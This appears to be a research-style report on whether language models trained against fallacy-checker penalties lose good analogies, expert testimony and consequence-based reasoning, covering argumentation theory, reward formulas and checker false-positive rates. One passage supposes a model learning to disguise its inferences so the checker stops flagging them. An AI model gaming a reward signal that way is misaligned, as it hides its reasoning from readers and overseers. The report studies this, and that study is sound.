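# Do models trained against fallacy checkers stop using analogies, expert testimony and reasoning from consequences?

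## What is a fallacy checker, and how can it shape what a model says?

A fallacy checker is a program that reads an argument and labels it as fallacious or not. Researchers build these checkers mainly for content moderation, debate analysis and work against misinformation. Some have also used them to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to argue better. The model gets a lower reward when the checker flags its text, so over many rounds of training it should learn to write text that gets flagged less often. Whether its arguments also improve depends on what the checker flags.

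One case comes from the test examples in Singh (2026), in *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*. A speaker observes that multiple studies have found regular exercise to be good for the heart, and concludes: "therefore I should start going to the gym more often." There is nothing wrong with this. The studies bear on the conclusion, and the speaker claims no more than a reason to go. Yet a classifier that Singh had trained on news comments labelled the sentence a fallacy. Singh puts the error down to two surface features, the words "studies" and "therefore". (A second version, which had also seen pairs of sound and unsound arguments in near-identical wording, let the sentence pass.)

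If a developer had used the first classifier to train a chatbot, subtracting a little reward for every flag, would the chatbot have learned to stop citing studies?

### Fallacies, and good arguments that prove nothing

*A Logical Fallacy-Informed Framework for Argument Generation* (Mouchel, Paul and colleagues, 2024) defines a fallacy as an error in reasoning that undermines an argument's validity. Its example is someone who credits daily vitamins for never having had the flu. *Are LLMs Good Zero-Shot Fallacy Classifiers?* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) quotes a stricter definition from earlier work, which counts as a fallacy any argument whose premises do not entail, or guarantee, its conclusion. For example, the premises that all mammals are warm-blooded and that whales are mammals entail that whales are warm-blooded.

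The stricter definition counts far too many good arguments as fallacies. Outside mathematics and logic, most arguments people rely on are defeasible, meaning they support a conclusion without guaranteeing it, and new information can overturn them. If a drug relieved symptoms in a large trial, that is a good reason to think it works, even though a better trial might show otherwise. Three forms of defeasible argument matter most for what follows.

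- An argument from analogy infers that what holds of one case holds of another because the two are alike in relevant ways. The neighbour's boiler is the same model and age as Ana's, and it broke down from limescale, so Ana's probably needs descaling.
- A testimonial argument infers that a claim is probably true because a person or body in a position to know asserts it. The pharmacist says that two medicines do not mix, so they probably do not.
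- An argument from consequences starts from what would follow from an act, a rule or a hypothesis, and draws a conclusion about it. A family that leaves after eight will hit the school traffic and miss the ferry, so it should leave earlier. The same form works for hypotheses: if a pipe were leaking, the water meter would creep up overnight, and it has not moved, so there is probably no leak.

Each of these can also go wrong. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, take their account of how this happens from the philosopher Douglas Walton, who catalogued more than sixty recurring patterns of everyday inference. Each pattern comes with critical questions, the standard checks that an argument of that kind has to pass. For expert opinion, one check is whether the person cited is an expert in the relevant field. An argument about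 the climate that cites a named climatologist passes this check, but the same argument citing a talk-show host fails it, which makes it the fallacy called "appeal to authority". On this account, the fault lies in a particular use of the form, never in the form itself, and this report uses "fallacy" in that sense from here on.

Some of the definitions that annotators work from don't respect this. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reproduces the definition of appeal to authority from CoCoLoFa, a widely used dataset of labelled news comments, which covers insisting that a claim is true simply because a *valid* expert made it, with no other evidence. Read literally, that definition makes the pharmacist's customer guilty of a fallacy. The annotation guide in *SLURG* (2025) instead requires that the authority's expertise be missing or questionable, and it exempts scientific consensus. The short definition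 in *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025) covers appeals to an authority figure or a group consensus without mentioning the quality of either. Definitions of false analogy vary in the same way. That dataset defines it as treating two different things equally, which could describe any analogy, since any two things differ somehow. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) adds the condition that the comparison rests on superficial similarities and ignores relevant differences. Two checkers can therefore disagree about the same good argument even when each applies its own definition correctly.

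### Two kinds of checker

The first kind is a fine-tuned classifier. A developer takes a fairly small language model that has already learned general patterns of English and trains it further on texts that people have labelled. Singh and two co-authors did this with ModernBERT and the CoCoLoFa comments. Their classifier labels a text as one of eight types of fallacy or "none", while Singh's earlier classifier returns only "valid" or "fallacious". Both derive the label from numerical scores, one for each possible answer, and training can use those scores too.

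Which arguments are at risk depends partly on the list of labels. CoCoLoFa's eight types include appeal to authority and slippery slope, which is the closest of the eight to bad reasoning from consequences. There is no label for false analogy, although a classifier might still give an analogy another label.

The second kind of checker is a general-purpose language model that receives the text with a question about it. Singh and colleagues tried several wordings. Their simplest prompt was the yes-or-no question "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?" A more careful one explained the two categories and asked for VALID or FALLACY, and a typed version listed the eight fallacies and asked for the name of one or the word "none". Other designs take several steps. In *Follow My Lead* (2025), the model sorts a fallacy into ever narrower classes, one of which is for premises too weak to support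 the conclusion. Pan and colleagues had the model pick out the premises and the conclusion, judge whether the premises entail the conclusion, and then name the fallacy. This method ranked last of the seven they compared. But the ranking mostly reflects how well models named fallacies, so it is weak evidence about how they treat good arguments.

A fine-tuned classifier needs labelled examples, which are expensive, and Pan and colleagues point out that it needs retraining whenever a new type of fallacy appears. A prompted model needs neither, but its verdicts depend heavily on the prompt, which can contain mistakes. One of Singh's prompts includes four worked examples, the first of which treats it as a fallacy to distrust a man's opinion on climate change because he is not a scientist. But whether the speaker has the relevant expertise is the critical question for testimony. A checker that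 followed this example would flag a reasonable challenge to a bad appeal to authority.

Two numbers describe how a checker errs. Its false positive rate is the share of good arguments that it flags as fallacious. Its precision is the share of flagged arguments that really are fallacious. They can come apart a long way. Imagine a checker that catches 90% of fallacies and wrongly flags 10% of good arguments. Give it 500 fallacies and 500 good arguments, and it raises 450 correct flags and 50 false ones, a precision of 90%. Give it 100 fallacies and 900 good arguments, and it raises 90 of each, so that half its flags are wrong. The false positive rate has not moved. The second mix is probably closer to what a capable model writes, which means that precision on a balanced test set may flatter a checker that someone intends to train with. (The 10% is only for illustration: on the deliberately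 tricky examples in Singh's study, false positive rates ran from 9% to 74%, depending on the checker and the prompt.)

### From verdict to training signal

Researchers call a language model that is being trained the "policy". The term treats the model as a set of probabilities over the possible answers to each question, and training changes those probabilities. A checker's verdict can affect training in two ways.

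The first is reinforcement learning. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt, a scoring procedure gives each a reward, and an update makes the better-paid answers likelier relative to the worse-paid ones. Developers routinely subtract penalties from the reward. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes penalties for repeated tool calls, overlong reasoning and malformed output. In an example from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a judge model marks with a yes or a no whether a piece of mathematical reasoning goes round in circles, and a yes costs 0.3 if the model has also failed to reach the exact answer. Put a fallacy checker in the judge's place and the result is a fallacy penalty:

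reward = quality of the answer − penalty × flag

where the flag is 1 if the checker objects and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the model writes four answers of equal quality, each worth a reward of 1, and the checker flags one, which lowers its reward by 0.3. A common training method compares each answer's reward with the average of the other three. The flagged answer gets 0.7 against an average of 1, a difference of −0.3, and each unflagged answer gets 1 against an average of 0.9, a difference of +0.1. The update therefore makes the flagged answer less likely and the others more likely, whether or not the flag was correct.

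Mouchel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell sound arguments from fallacious ones, then used its raw scores, rather than yes-or-no labels, to reward a policy for writing short arguments on debate topics.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) shows a model taking on writing habits that its judge rewards, though the judge assessed argument quality in general, not fallacies. A small model from Google's Gemma family wrote eight answers to each of a set of moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels. The same model then compared the answers in pairs, and the winners received higher rewards. Between the first and second pass through the dilemmas, "because" became rarer, while "must" and "should" became more common by about one standard deviation, a large shift. Of all the features that changed consistently, the reward favoured such words most. The study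 tracked only wording and sentence structure, so it doesn't show whether the model also changed the kinds of argument it used.

The second way is preference training, which does without an explicit reward. The developer supplies pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and one as rejected, and the update widens the gap between their probabilities. In the best-known method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), training minimises the quantity

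−log σ( β · [ log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − log(π(b)/π₀(b)) ] )

where a is the preferred answer, b the rejected one, π the probability under the policy and π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before this training. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the policy may drift from the copy. The quantity shrinks as the policy comes to favour a over b more strongly than the copy did. A fallacy penalty here simply means that the flagged text takes the place of b.

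The source of the preference pairs affects how errors enter the training data. Mouchel and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write four fallacies for each argument in an existing collection, then ranked every one below the original without using a checker. The accuracy of these pairs depended on ChatGPT following the instruction and on the collection being free of fallacies, as the researchers assumed. (Their own method, FIPO, adds a term that also trains the policy to recognise which fallacy the rejected text commits.) *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026), which targeted propaganda, relied more on a checker. A detector first sorted news articles into propaganda and non-propaganda, a language model wrote a counterpart of the opposite kind for each article, and the text labelled propaganda in each pair became the rejected one. If the detector misclassifies an article, the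 article ends up on the wrong side of its pair and the policy still learns from it.

### Better use, avoidance or disguise

Sometimes an analogy, an expert's word or an appeal to consequences is the best argument available. The question is whether a model uses these forms less often *in those situations* after training with a fallacy penalty. A drop in overall use would not answer this, since some of the arguments that disappear may be bad ones. At least three things could happen, and the exercise sentence can illustrate them all.

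1. Selective use. The model keeps citing studies where there are relevant ones, and stops citing a celebrity's fitness routine as though it were evidence. This is what the developer wants.
2. Avoidance. The model cites studies less often even where they are the best evidence to be had. It might explain how exercise strengthens the heart muscle, which is a different and perhaps weaker argument for going to the gym, or it might give no reason at all.
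3. Disguise. The model keeps the inference and drops the words that reveal it. It writes that exercise is good for the heart and that more trips to the gym would be wise, and a reader can no longer see that the claim rests on studies, let alone ask which ones.

A model could do one of these with analogies and another with testimony. All three would lower the number of flags, so to tell them apart, someone would have to count the argument forms themselves, before and after training, and judge in each case whether the form was the right one to use. The counting, at least, looks feasible, since *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) sorts thousands of passages of model output by Walton's patterns. It puts argument from consequences at about 8% of the models' reasoning and about 16% of the justifications they gave.

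Nobody appears to have tracked how a model's use of analogy, expert testimony and reasoning from consequences changes when it is trained against a fallacy checker. Repeated searches found no such experiment. The closest work is by Mouchel and colleagues, who measured how often the trained models' arguments still counted as fallacies and how often judges preferred them, but not which forms of argument the models kept.

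## When is an argument from analogy, expert testimony or consequences a good one?

A fallacy penalty does little damage as long as the checker flags only bad arguments, so a lot depends on what separates good appeals to experts, analogies and consequences from bad ones. Philosophers and psychologists who study argument mostly agree that an argument's wording doesn't determine whether it is good. They disagree about what does, and some would like to stop using the word "fallacy" altogether.

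*Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which Walton wrote with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno, is the standard reference for his patterns, or schemes, and their critical questions.

### Expert testimony

The scheme for expert opinion has two premises: the source is an expert in some field, and the source asserts a claim that belongs to that field. The conclusion is that the claim is true. Six critical questions go with it:

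1. How credible is the source as an expert?
2. Does the claim fall within the source's own field?
3. What exactly did the source assert, and does it imply the claim?
4. Is the source personally trustworthy?
5. Do other experts agree?
6. Does the source have evidence for the assertion?

Suppose Ana's pharmacist tells her that she should not take two of her medicines together. If the pharmacist is qualified, knows the research and has nothing to sell, the argument is a good one. But if the warning was about a much higher dose than Ana takes, the argument fails on the third question.

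Ana can use the questions to see what to check, but not to decide how much weight to give a middling answer, such as when the pharmacist is well qualified but a colleague disagrees. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford developed an account of argument that quantifies this weight. They wanted to explain why arguments with the same structure can differ so much in strength. For example, "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook fallacy, but few people would object to calling a drug safe because fifty studies in a medical journal had found no side effects.

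On their account, confidence in a claim is a probability, and Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change it. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, extended this to the person who offers the argument. For the simplest case, let h be the claim and e the fact that a source asserts it. Confidence after hearing the source should be

P(h | e) = P(e | h) · P(h) / [ P(e | h) · P(h) + P(e | ¬h) · P(¬h) ]

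where P(h) is the confidence beforehand, P(e | h) is the chance that the source would assert the claim if it were true, and P(e | ¬h) is the chance that the source would assert it if it were false.

Say Ana's initial confidence that the medicines clash is 0.3, and her pharmacist gives such a warning 90% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. In a hundred cases like hers, the medicines would clash in 30, and the pharmacist would warn her in 27 of those. In the other 70, the pharmacist would warn her 14 times by mistake. So 27 out of 41 warnings would be correct, and Ana's confidence should rise to about 0.66. An argument of the same form is much weaker if the warning comes from a relative who distrusts pills in general, with rates of 60% and 50%. The relative would give 18 correct warnings and 35 mistaken ones, so Ana's confidence should rise only to about 0.34.

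The strength of testimony depends on the ratio between the two rates, which is 4.5 for the pharmacist and 1.2 for the relative. Nine such relatives, judging independently, would be needed to shift Ana's belief as far as the one pharmacist does. A source with a ratio of exactly 1 should not change anyone's belief, however often the source repeats the claim. A known liar has a ratio below 1, so his assertion is a reason to believe the opposite.

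Hahn and colleagues also treat the source's reliability as a separate variable. A simple version assumes that a reliable source asserts the claim exactly when it is true, while an unreliable one asserts it at a fixed rate whether or not it is true. The pharmacist's figures then correspond to a 70% chance of being reliable, and the relative's to a 10% chance. *The appeal to expert opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a fuller model that represents expertise and trustworthiness separately, which turns Walton's first and fourth questions into quantities. In two experiments, Harris and colleagues found that people's ratings of how convincing an expert made a claim were broadly consistent with the model. This suggests that people make the distinction fairly well without being taught it, though it doesn't prove that the model is the right standard.

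*Don't worry, be gappy! On the unproblematic gappiness of alleged fallacies* (Paglieri, 2016) compares two arguments that homeopathy probably works, one because Hollywood celebrities say it does and the other because medical practitioners say so. Paglieri finds the second much stronger, partly because people expect doctors to be sceptical of homeopathy. In Bayesian terms, doctors would seldom endorse homeopathy if it didn't work, which raises the likelihood ratio.

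But the starting probability matters too. If Ana had begun at 0.01, a source as good as her pharmacist would have brought her only to about 0.04. A good expert can therefore support a claim that remains improbable, and it would be an overstatement to conclude that the claim is "probably true". These numbers are usually missing from the argument, so both readers and checkers have to supply them from background knowledge.

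### Analogy

The scheme for argument from analogy has two premises, that two cases are similar and that the first has some feature. The critical questions are whether the first case really has that feature, whether the two cases differ in ways that undermine the comparison, and whether another case similar to the first lacks the feature.

The question about differences carries most of the weight, and on its own it isn't much help, because it leaves open which differences count.

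In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse sorts the properties involved in an analogy into three groups. One of her examples compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy includes colour and shininess, which billiard balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of properties of billiard balls that molecules may or may not share, because nobody has checked yet. This third group makes the comparison useful, because someone who argues from analogy is predicting that a property in the neutral group will turn out to belong in the positive one.

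Hesse's test for a good analogy requires that the properties of the familiar case be causally connected, and that the two cases not differ in anything essential to that connection.

Paul Bartha, in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), turned this into two requirements that also cover analogies without a causal basis, such as those in mathematics. The first, prior association, is that the known similarities must be clearly connected, within the familiar case, to the feature that the argument carries over to the new case. The second, potential for generalisation, is that there must be some reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

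In the example of Ana's boiler, her neighbour's boiler broke down because of limescale, which builds up over the years as hard water runs through a narrow heat exchanger. Age, design and water supply therefore affect the risk of a breakdown, but the colour of the casing does not. The argument would be no better if the boilers also had the same colour, the same installer and the same kind of cupboard around them. A single relevant difference could defeat it. For example, if Ana has a water softener, the cause of her neighbour's breakdown does not apply to her boiler.

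Bartha claims only that meeting both requirements makes an analogy's conclusion plausible enough to take seriously, which is weaker than making it probable. The conclusion "so it is worth having the boiler checked" needs less support from the comparison than "so the boiler probably needs descaling", and much less than "so the boiler is about to fail". Someone judging an analogy therefore has to consider the strength of the speaker's conclusion as well as the two cases.

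### Reasoning from consequences

Several quite different inferences go under this name.

In the most familiar argument from consequences, the premise is that good (or bad) consequences will plausibly follow if someone does something, and the conclusion is that they should (or should not) do it. The critical questions for this scheme are how likely the consequences are, what evidence there is for them, and whether there are opposing consequences. A family that plans to leave before eight to catch the ferry has a good argument if traffic really is bad after eight, but a weaker one if leaving early means driving on three hours' sleep.

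Some arguments from consequences depend on a chain of events. Suppose a teacher argues against letting one pupil retake a test because others will ask for the same, the school will find it hard to refuse them, the staff will run out of time to write new papers, and the end-of-term reports will go out late. Even if each step has a probability of 0.8, given that the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. With eight such steps it would be about 0.17. People often call this a slippery slope argument, and the usual mistake is to treat the last step as certain because each step is likely.

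That doesn't make all such arguments bad. If each of four steps has a probability of 0.95, the chance of reaching the final outcome is still about 0.81. Even a 41% risk may be reason enough to avoid the first step if the outcome is serious, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. The argument also depends on how likely the outcome is without the first step. If the reports usually go out late anyway, allowing the retake may add little to the risk.

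Consequences can also test a hypothesis, as with the leaking pipe and the water meter. If a leak would always move the meter, and the meter has not moved overnight, there cannot be a leak. But when the meter has moved and a plumber concludes that there is probably a leak, the argument has the form "if A then B; B; therefore A". Logic textbooks call this affirming the consequent and list it as a formal fallacy, since B might have another cause.

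The strength of the plumber's argument depends on how common those other causes are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 homes have a leak, and the meter creeps up in 95% of the homes with a leak and in 5% of those without one, perhaps because of a dripping tap. The meter will then creep up in 95 homes with a leak and 45 without, so about 68% of the homes with a moving meter have a leak. If half of the homes without a leak run a washing machine at night, the figure drops to about 17%. Paglieri similarly argues that a person with a fever can reasonably conclude that he has the flu if other explanations of the fever are unlikely enough. Boudry goes further in *Why Fallacies Don’t Exist*, arguing that people would have no causal knowledge without this kind of reasoning.

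There is, however, a real error close by, which is to reject a factual claim because its truth would be unwelcome. A surveyor tells a couple that their house is sinking. They reply: "If the surveyor is right, we can't sell the house, so the surveyor must be wrong." The difficulty of selling a sinking house is the same whether or not theirs is sinking, so it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence. (It could well justify paying for a second survey. But that would be a decision about what to do, and consequences do bear on those.)

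A sensible neighbour, by contrast, might say, "If the surveyor were right, these cracks would have widened over the winter, and they haven't, so the surveyor is probably wrong." The two arguments begin in much the same way and reach the same conclusion, so they look alike to anyone skimming. But the neighbour doubts the surveyor because a predicted consequence failed to appear, while the other speakers merely dislike the consequence.

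### The fallacy fork

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that because good and bad arguments can look so alike, cataloguing fallacies may have been a mistake from the start. They describe a dilemma called the fallacy fork. A strict definition of a fallacy covers only arguments whose conclusions are supposed to follow with certainty or something close to it. Such arguments are plainly bad, but hardly anybody makes them. A definition loose enough to fit what people really say also covers plenty of good arguments.

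Their main examples are other fallacies, such as inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Nobody thinks that this is enough by itself. A more typical argument is "I ate a wild mushroom and felt sick a few hours later, so it was probably the mushroom." That is sensible, since mushrooms can be poisonous and nausea is a common symptom. It becomes less sensible if the speaker gets airsick and is sitting in a plane that has just taken off, even though the form of the argument is the same.

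The fork also applies to testimony. People who cite a pharmacist are almost always arguing that a claim is probably true, not that it must be, so the strength of the argument depends on the pharmacist. Boudry and colleagues say that deferring to experts is often rational, and that treating every appeal to authority as defective would undermine most of what people know, since they learned it from others. They also describe how people can use fallacy labels to attack sound evidence. For example, a prominent creationist accused defenders of evolution of appealing to authority, and climate sceptics object to an "appeal to popularity" when someone cites the consensus of an expert panel.

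The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, reprinted part of a later essay in which Boudry recalls that he used to send students to find fallacies in newspapers and political debates. They began to see fallacies everywhere and stopped engaging with what the arguments said, and most of the fallacies they reported turned out, on closer inspection, not to be fallacies. When he tried the exercise himself, he mostly found nothing. This is one teacher's recollection, and he was already losing faith in fallacy theory. Still, the students were doing the same job as a fallacy checker, and by his account they produced a great many false positives.

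### Can the idea of a fallacy be saved?

The claim that strictly defined fallacies are rare rests on limited evidence. Boudry and colleagues infer it largely from textbooks' use of invented examples. Ariel, in *The Fallacy Guide*, points out that this could just as well reflect the habits of textbook writers, and describes a course at Tel Aviv University in which students collect examples from public debate. Dufour (2023) notes that it is hard to give indisputable evidence of how common fallacies are, which is a problem whether one claims they are frequent or rare.

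Some errors seem to be both clear-cut and common. *Escaping The Fallacy Fork* (Boudry, 2017) reports that critics have proposed misrepresenting an opponent and arguing in a circle as examples. Boudry himself accepts the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses two probabilities. Ana's pharmacist gives a false warning in 20% of the cases where there is no danger. Ana would commit a version of the fallacy if she concluded from this that the warning she received has only a 20% chance of being false. The correct figure is 34%. Rejecting unwelcome facts may also belong on the list, at least when people do it openly. So the fork does not rule out every fallacy. It applies most strongly to fallacies named after a form of argument that is often fine, such as "appeal to authority".

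*The Pragma-Dialectical Approach to the Fallacies Revisited (2023)* presents a theory on which a fallacy is a violation of the rules of a discussion that aims to resolve a disagreement, rather than a fault in the argument's structure. Silencing an opponent with threats is one example. Boudry and colleagues object that many supposed fallacies are errors a person can make alone, and that two arguments offered at the same point in the same discussion can differ in strength. Both objections seem right for testimony. Ana's relative may follow every rule of polite discussion and still be a poor source on medicines.

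Walton considers a fallacy a misuse of a form of argument that is reasonable in other cases. He describes fallacies as arguments that are correct to some degree but that the speaker presses too aggressively. Boudry and colleagues, who quote this description, reply that it is unhelpful because too much of anything is bad by definition.

This is a fair objection to that one formula, but it does less damage to the schemes, because their critical questions spell out much of what "too aggressively" means. For example, the speaker may have cited an expert from the wrong field, ignored the other experts, or left out a difference that breaks the analogy. Boudry's own essay has a list of questions about authorities that is close to Walton's: whether the expert really knows the field, has a good record on similar claims, has a reason to lie, and is trusted by others. Boudry and Walton disagree much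 more about the label than about how to judge the pharmacist.

Aikin (2016), in *A (Modest) Defense of Fallacy Theory*, thinks the label "fallacy" is worth keeping. He concedes that very few real arguments match the textbook pattern, but compares the word to "negligence", which covers many kinds of act and has blurred edges, yet still picks out something worth criticising, roughly a failure to be as careful as one could and should have been. For Aikin, a charge of fallacy opens an exchange in which the speaker has to defend the argument, perhaps by adding evidence or explaining a connection, and may succeed. Boudry and colleagues take a similar view, except that they would drop the word. They suggest using the lessons of fallacy theory to ask what else would have to be true for an argument to work.

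This defence doesn't transfer easily to a fallacy penalty. Aikin defends the flag as a prompt for further questions. Under a plain penalty, the flag is a verdict that lowers the reward, and the model has no chance to answer it before the update.

There remains the strict standard on which an argument is fallacious unless its premises guarantee its conclusion. A good appeal to expertise can meet even that, with a little rewriting. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, built a system that restates everyday arguments so that the conclusion follows necessarily. Where an argument is not already deductive, the trick is to add a connecting premise: if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true. Ryu and colleagues confirm that this works for sixty of Walton's patterns. Ana's argument becomes:

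- The pharmacist is an expert on medicines and asserts that these two do not mix.
- If an expert on medicines asserts that these two do not mix, then they do not mix.
- Therefore, they do not mix.

The argument is now logically valid, and the only doubt is about its second premise, which is too strong because experts make mistakes. Ana could make the premise believable, for instance by adding that the expert is honest and that no other expert disagrees, and by concluding only that she has good reason not to take the two together. The Bayesian calculation is a similar restatement. The result of 0.66 follows from the three numbers, so only those numbers are open to dispute. Wehr (2015), in *Rigorous Deductive Argumentation for Socially Relevant Issues*, defends the general claim that common kinds of defeasible reasoning, including the argument from expert opinion, fit within ordinary deductive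 logic. He sees the benefit as making people state their weak assumptions explicitly.

Bad arguments can also be restated deductively. If a Hollywood celebrity replaces the pharmacist, the restated argument is still valid, but nobody should accept its connecting premise. So restating an argument deductively can't show that it is a good one. But since a speaker can always supply a missing guarantee by adding a sentence, its absence is a poor reason to call an argument fallacious.

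Paglieri discusses an objection by David Godden and Frank Zenker that this is too generous, because a defender of an alleged fallacy always has to add something that is not in the text, such as probabilities or facts about the context. He replies that ordinary good arguments have gaps too. Data from Ryu and colleagues partly support his reply. Across the 3,175 arguments that their system restated, on average about 41% of the premises were unstated in the original text.

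Anyone judging an argument therefore has to fill in much of what it leaves unstated, and may do so wrongly. Ryu and colleagues give the example of a speaker who means that a particular medicine reduces cold symptoms, but whose claim is restated as being about all medicines. A checker that read the argument this way would find a mistake that the checker itself had introduced.

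## How often do fallacy checkers flag good arguments?

A checker can also flag good arguments because its definition of a fallacy is broad enough to include them. Developers mostly take their definitions from public datasets of labelled texts, and the datasets differ in how they classify appeals to experts, analogies and reasoning from consequences.

### What the labels cover

In *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues (2020) ran a competition to detect fourteen propaganda techniques in news articles. One is appeal to authority, which they define as stating that a claim is true simply because a valid expert supports it, without any other supporting evidence. They treat citing a non-expert as a special case. So Ana's pharmacist falls under the main definition, and the Hollywood celebrity under the special case. This definition makes some sense for a competition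 about spotting persuasion, because propagandists do cite real experts. But Pan and colleagues later used an earlier version of the same corpus to test how well models classify fallacies.

*A Closer Look at the Self-Verification Abilities of Large Language Models* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces FALLACIES, a dataset covering 232 types of fallacy. Its definition of appeal to authority is nearly the same as CoCoLoFa's. FALLACIES has separate labels for citing people who lack the relevant expertise, so its "appeal to authority" label mainly covers citing real experts.

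The definition by Helwe, Calamai and colleagues (2023), in *MAFALDA*, is kinder. It requires that the authority's expertise be missing or questionable, and it exempts scientific consensus. But each definition in MAFALDA comes with a template, and the one for appeal to authority reads roughly: someone seen as an authority on the relevant facts claims P, therefore P. An annotator who goes by the definition would let Ana's argument pass, while one who goes by the template might not. (The exemption doesn't help her, since one pharmacist is not a consensus.)

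FALLACIES has a "weak analogy" label for comparisons between things that are more unlike than alike. On Bartha's account, this test is wrong because it gives irrelevant differences the same weight as relevant ones. MAFALDA defines false analogy as a comparison based on superficial resemblance, which is closer to Bartha's test. The fourteen propaganda techniques include neither false analogy nor slippery slope.

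Some labels for reasoning from consequences fit only bad arguments, but others also fit good ones. In FALLACIES, "appeal to consequences" covers only the mistake of the couple with the sinking house, who rejected a claim because its truth would be unwelcome. The dataset also reasonably requires a slippery slope to involve an "unwarranted" connection between events. But its list includes *reductio ad absurdum*, defined as disproving a proposition by following its implications to an absurd conclusion. This is a valid way to argue, and mathematicians use it often. MAFALDA describes a slippery slope as the claim that a small step will *inevitably* end badly, but its template omits "inevitably", so the teacher's argument about retaking tests would fit the template even with every probability stated.

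Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues (2025), in *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus*, explain more carefully what a good argument looks like. They sort 25 fallacies by the kind of inference each attempts, and describe a credible form of that inference. For testimony, the credible form requires a credible and qualified source, and the fallacies include appeals to irrelevant authorities and vaguely identified sources.

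Their rules for slippery slopes are less helpful. Annotators check whether both events are intentional, whether the second is a more extreme version of the first, and whether the speaker presents the first as an indirect cause of the second. Suppose a school has let one pupil retake a test in each of the last five years, and each time has had to let the whole class retake it within a month. A teacher's warning that this will happen again is well supported, but it still meets all three conditions, since none of them concerns the evidence for the link.

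This gap probably exists because Blodgett and colleagues favoured fallacies that people can identify from the text alone. They did so because annotators who knew different things about a subject made different judgments. But whether the consequences predicted by a slippery slope argument are likely, or a source is reliable, usually depends on facts outside the text. The annotators agreed well, perhaps partly because they left out these questions, which separate good arguments from bad ones.

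### How far annotators agree

Researchers often report agreement between annotators as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Blodgett and colleagues' annotators reached 0.69 to 0.86, which is high for this task. Among the earlier datasets that Helwe and colleagues list, a collection of Reddit comments had a kappa of 0.38 to 0.64, depending on the fallacy. Some teams have their annotators discuss their differences and settle on one label, so the data used to train a classifier doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

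Helwe and colleagues allow a passage to have several labels, including "no fallacy". One of their examples is "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" Readers may see this as a plausible warning or an appeal to fear, depending on whether they think the virus spreads on surfaces.

Labels of "no fallacy" can be wrong too. Helwe and colleagues re-annotated 200 texts from older datasets and found fallacies in some of the 71 originally labeled non-fallacious. They attribute this to the Reddit collection, whose annotators had looked for only one type of fallacy in each text. If a checker correctly flagged another type in such a text, the flag would be counted as a false positive.

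Helwe and colleagues also warn against using models trained for this task to flag text without manual verification. A fallacy penalty normally relies on such unverified flags, since no human could check every verdict in a training run.

### Singh's measurements

Singh's study with the exercise example, presented at a student workshop at a large computational linguistics conference, is useful here because it counts false alarms directly. The test set has 300 short arguments, half valid and half fallacious. Singh found most of them on Reddit by searching for phrases such as "is this a fallacy?" and lightly paraphrased them. Some others come from educational websites. About 60% of the valid arguments contain phrases like "experts say" or "therefore", so that the test would reveal checkers that react to wording.

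The classifier that Singh trained on CoCoLoFa alone flagged 96 of the 150 valid arguments, or 64%. It also flagged 84% of the fallacies, so it was only about 1.3 times as likely to flag a fallacy as a valid argument. The ratio for Ana's relative, who distrusts pills in general, was 1.2.

A developer who relied on the usual benchmark would not have expected this. The same classifier labeled 86.4% of CoCoLoFa's own test comments correctly, and its scores there imply a false positive rate of about 14%.

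Singh then added 703 contrast pairs, written by GPT-4, to the training data. Each pair has a sound and an unsound argument in similar wording. In one, the sound half is "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry", and the unsound half concludes that he must be a terrible guitar player. A classifier that flags every "so" would wrongly flag the sound half. With three copies of each pair in the training data, the false positive rate fell to 26.7%, or 40 of the 150, and the share of fallacies caught rose to 95.3%. The score on CoCoLoFa's test comments hardly changed, so nobody could have told from that benchmark which of the two classifiers raised more false alarms on Reddit.

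The pairs may have taught the classifier a new shortcut. In the two examples Singh prints to explain the method, only the unsound half of each pair contains "must". If that is common among the 703 pairs, the classifier could have learned partly to flag overconfident wording, though Singh did not test this.

Singh read through the 40 remaining false positives and found three patterns:

- The classifier took reasonable worries about a source's credibility, such as who had funded a study, for personal attacks.
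- It treated sound either-or reasoning as a false choice between two options.
- It rejected slippery slope arguments, and generalisations from examples, that had evidence behind them.

The last pattern directly affects reasoning from consequences. The first matters for testimony because asking who paid an expert is one way to ask Walton's question about whether the expert is personally trustworthy. Singh doesn't say how many of the 40 belong to each pattern, and doesn't mention any analogies or good appeals to experts among them.

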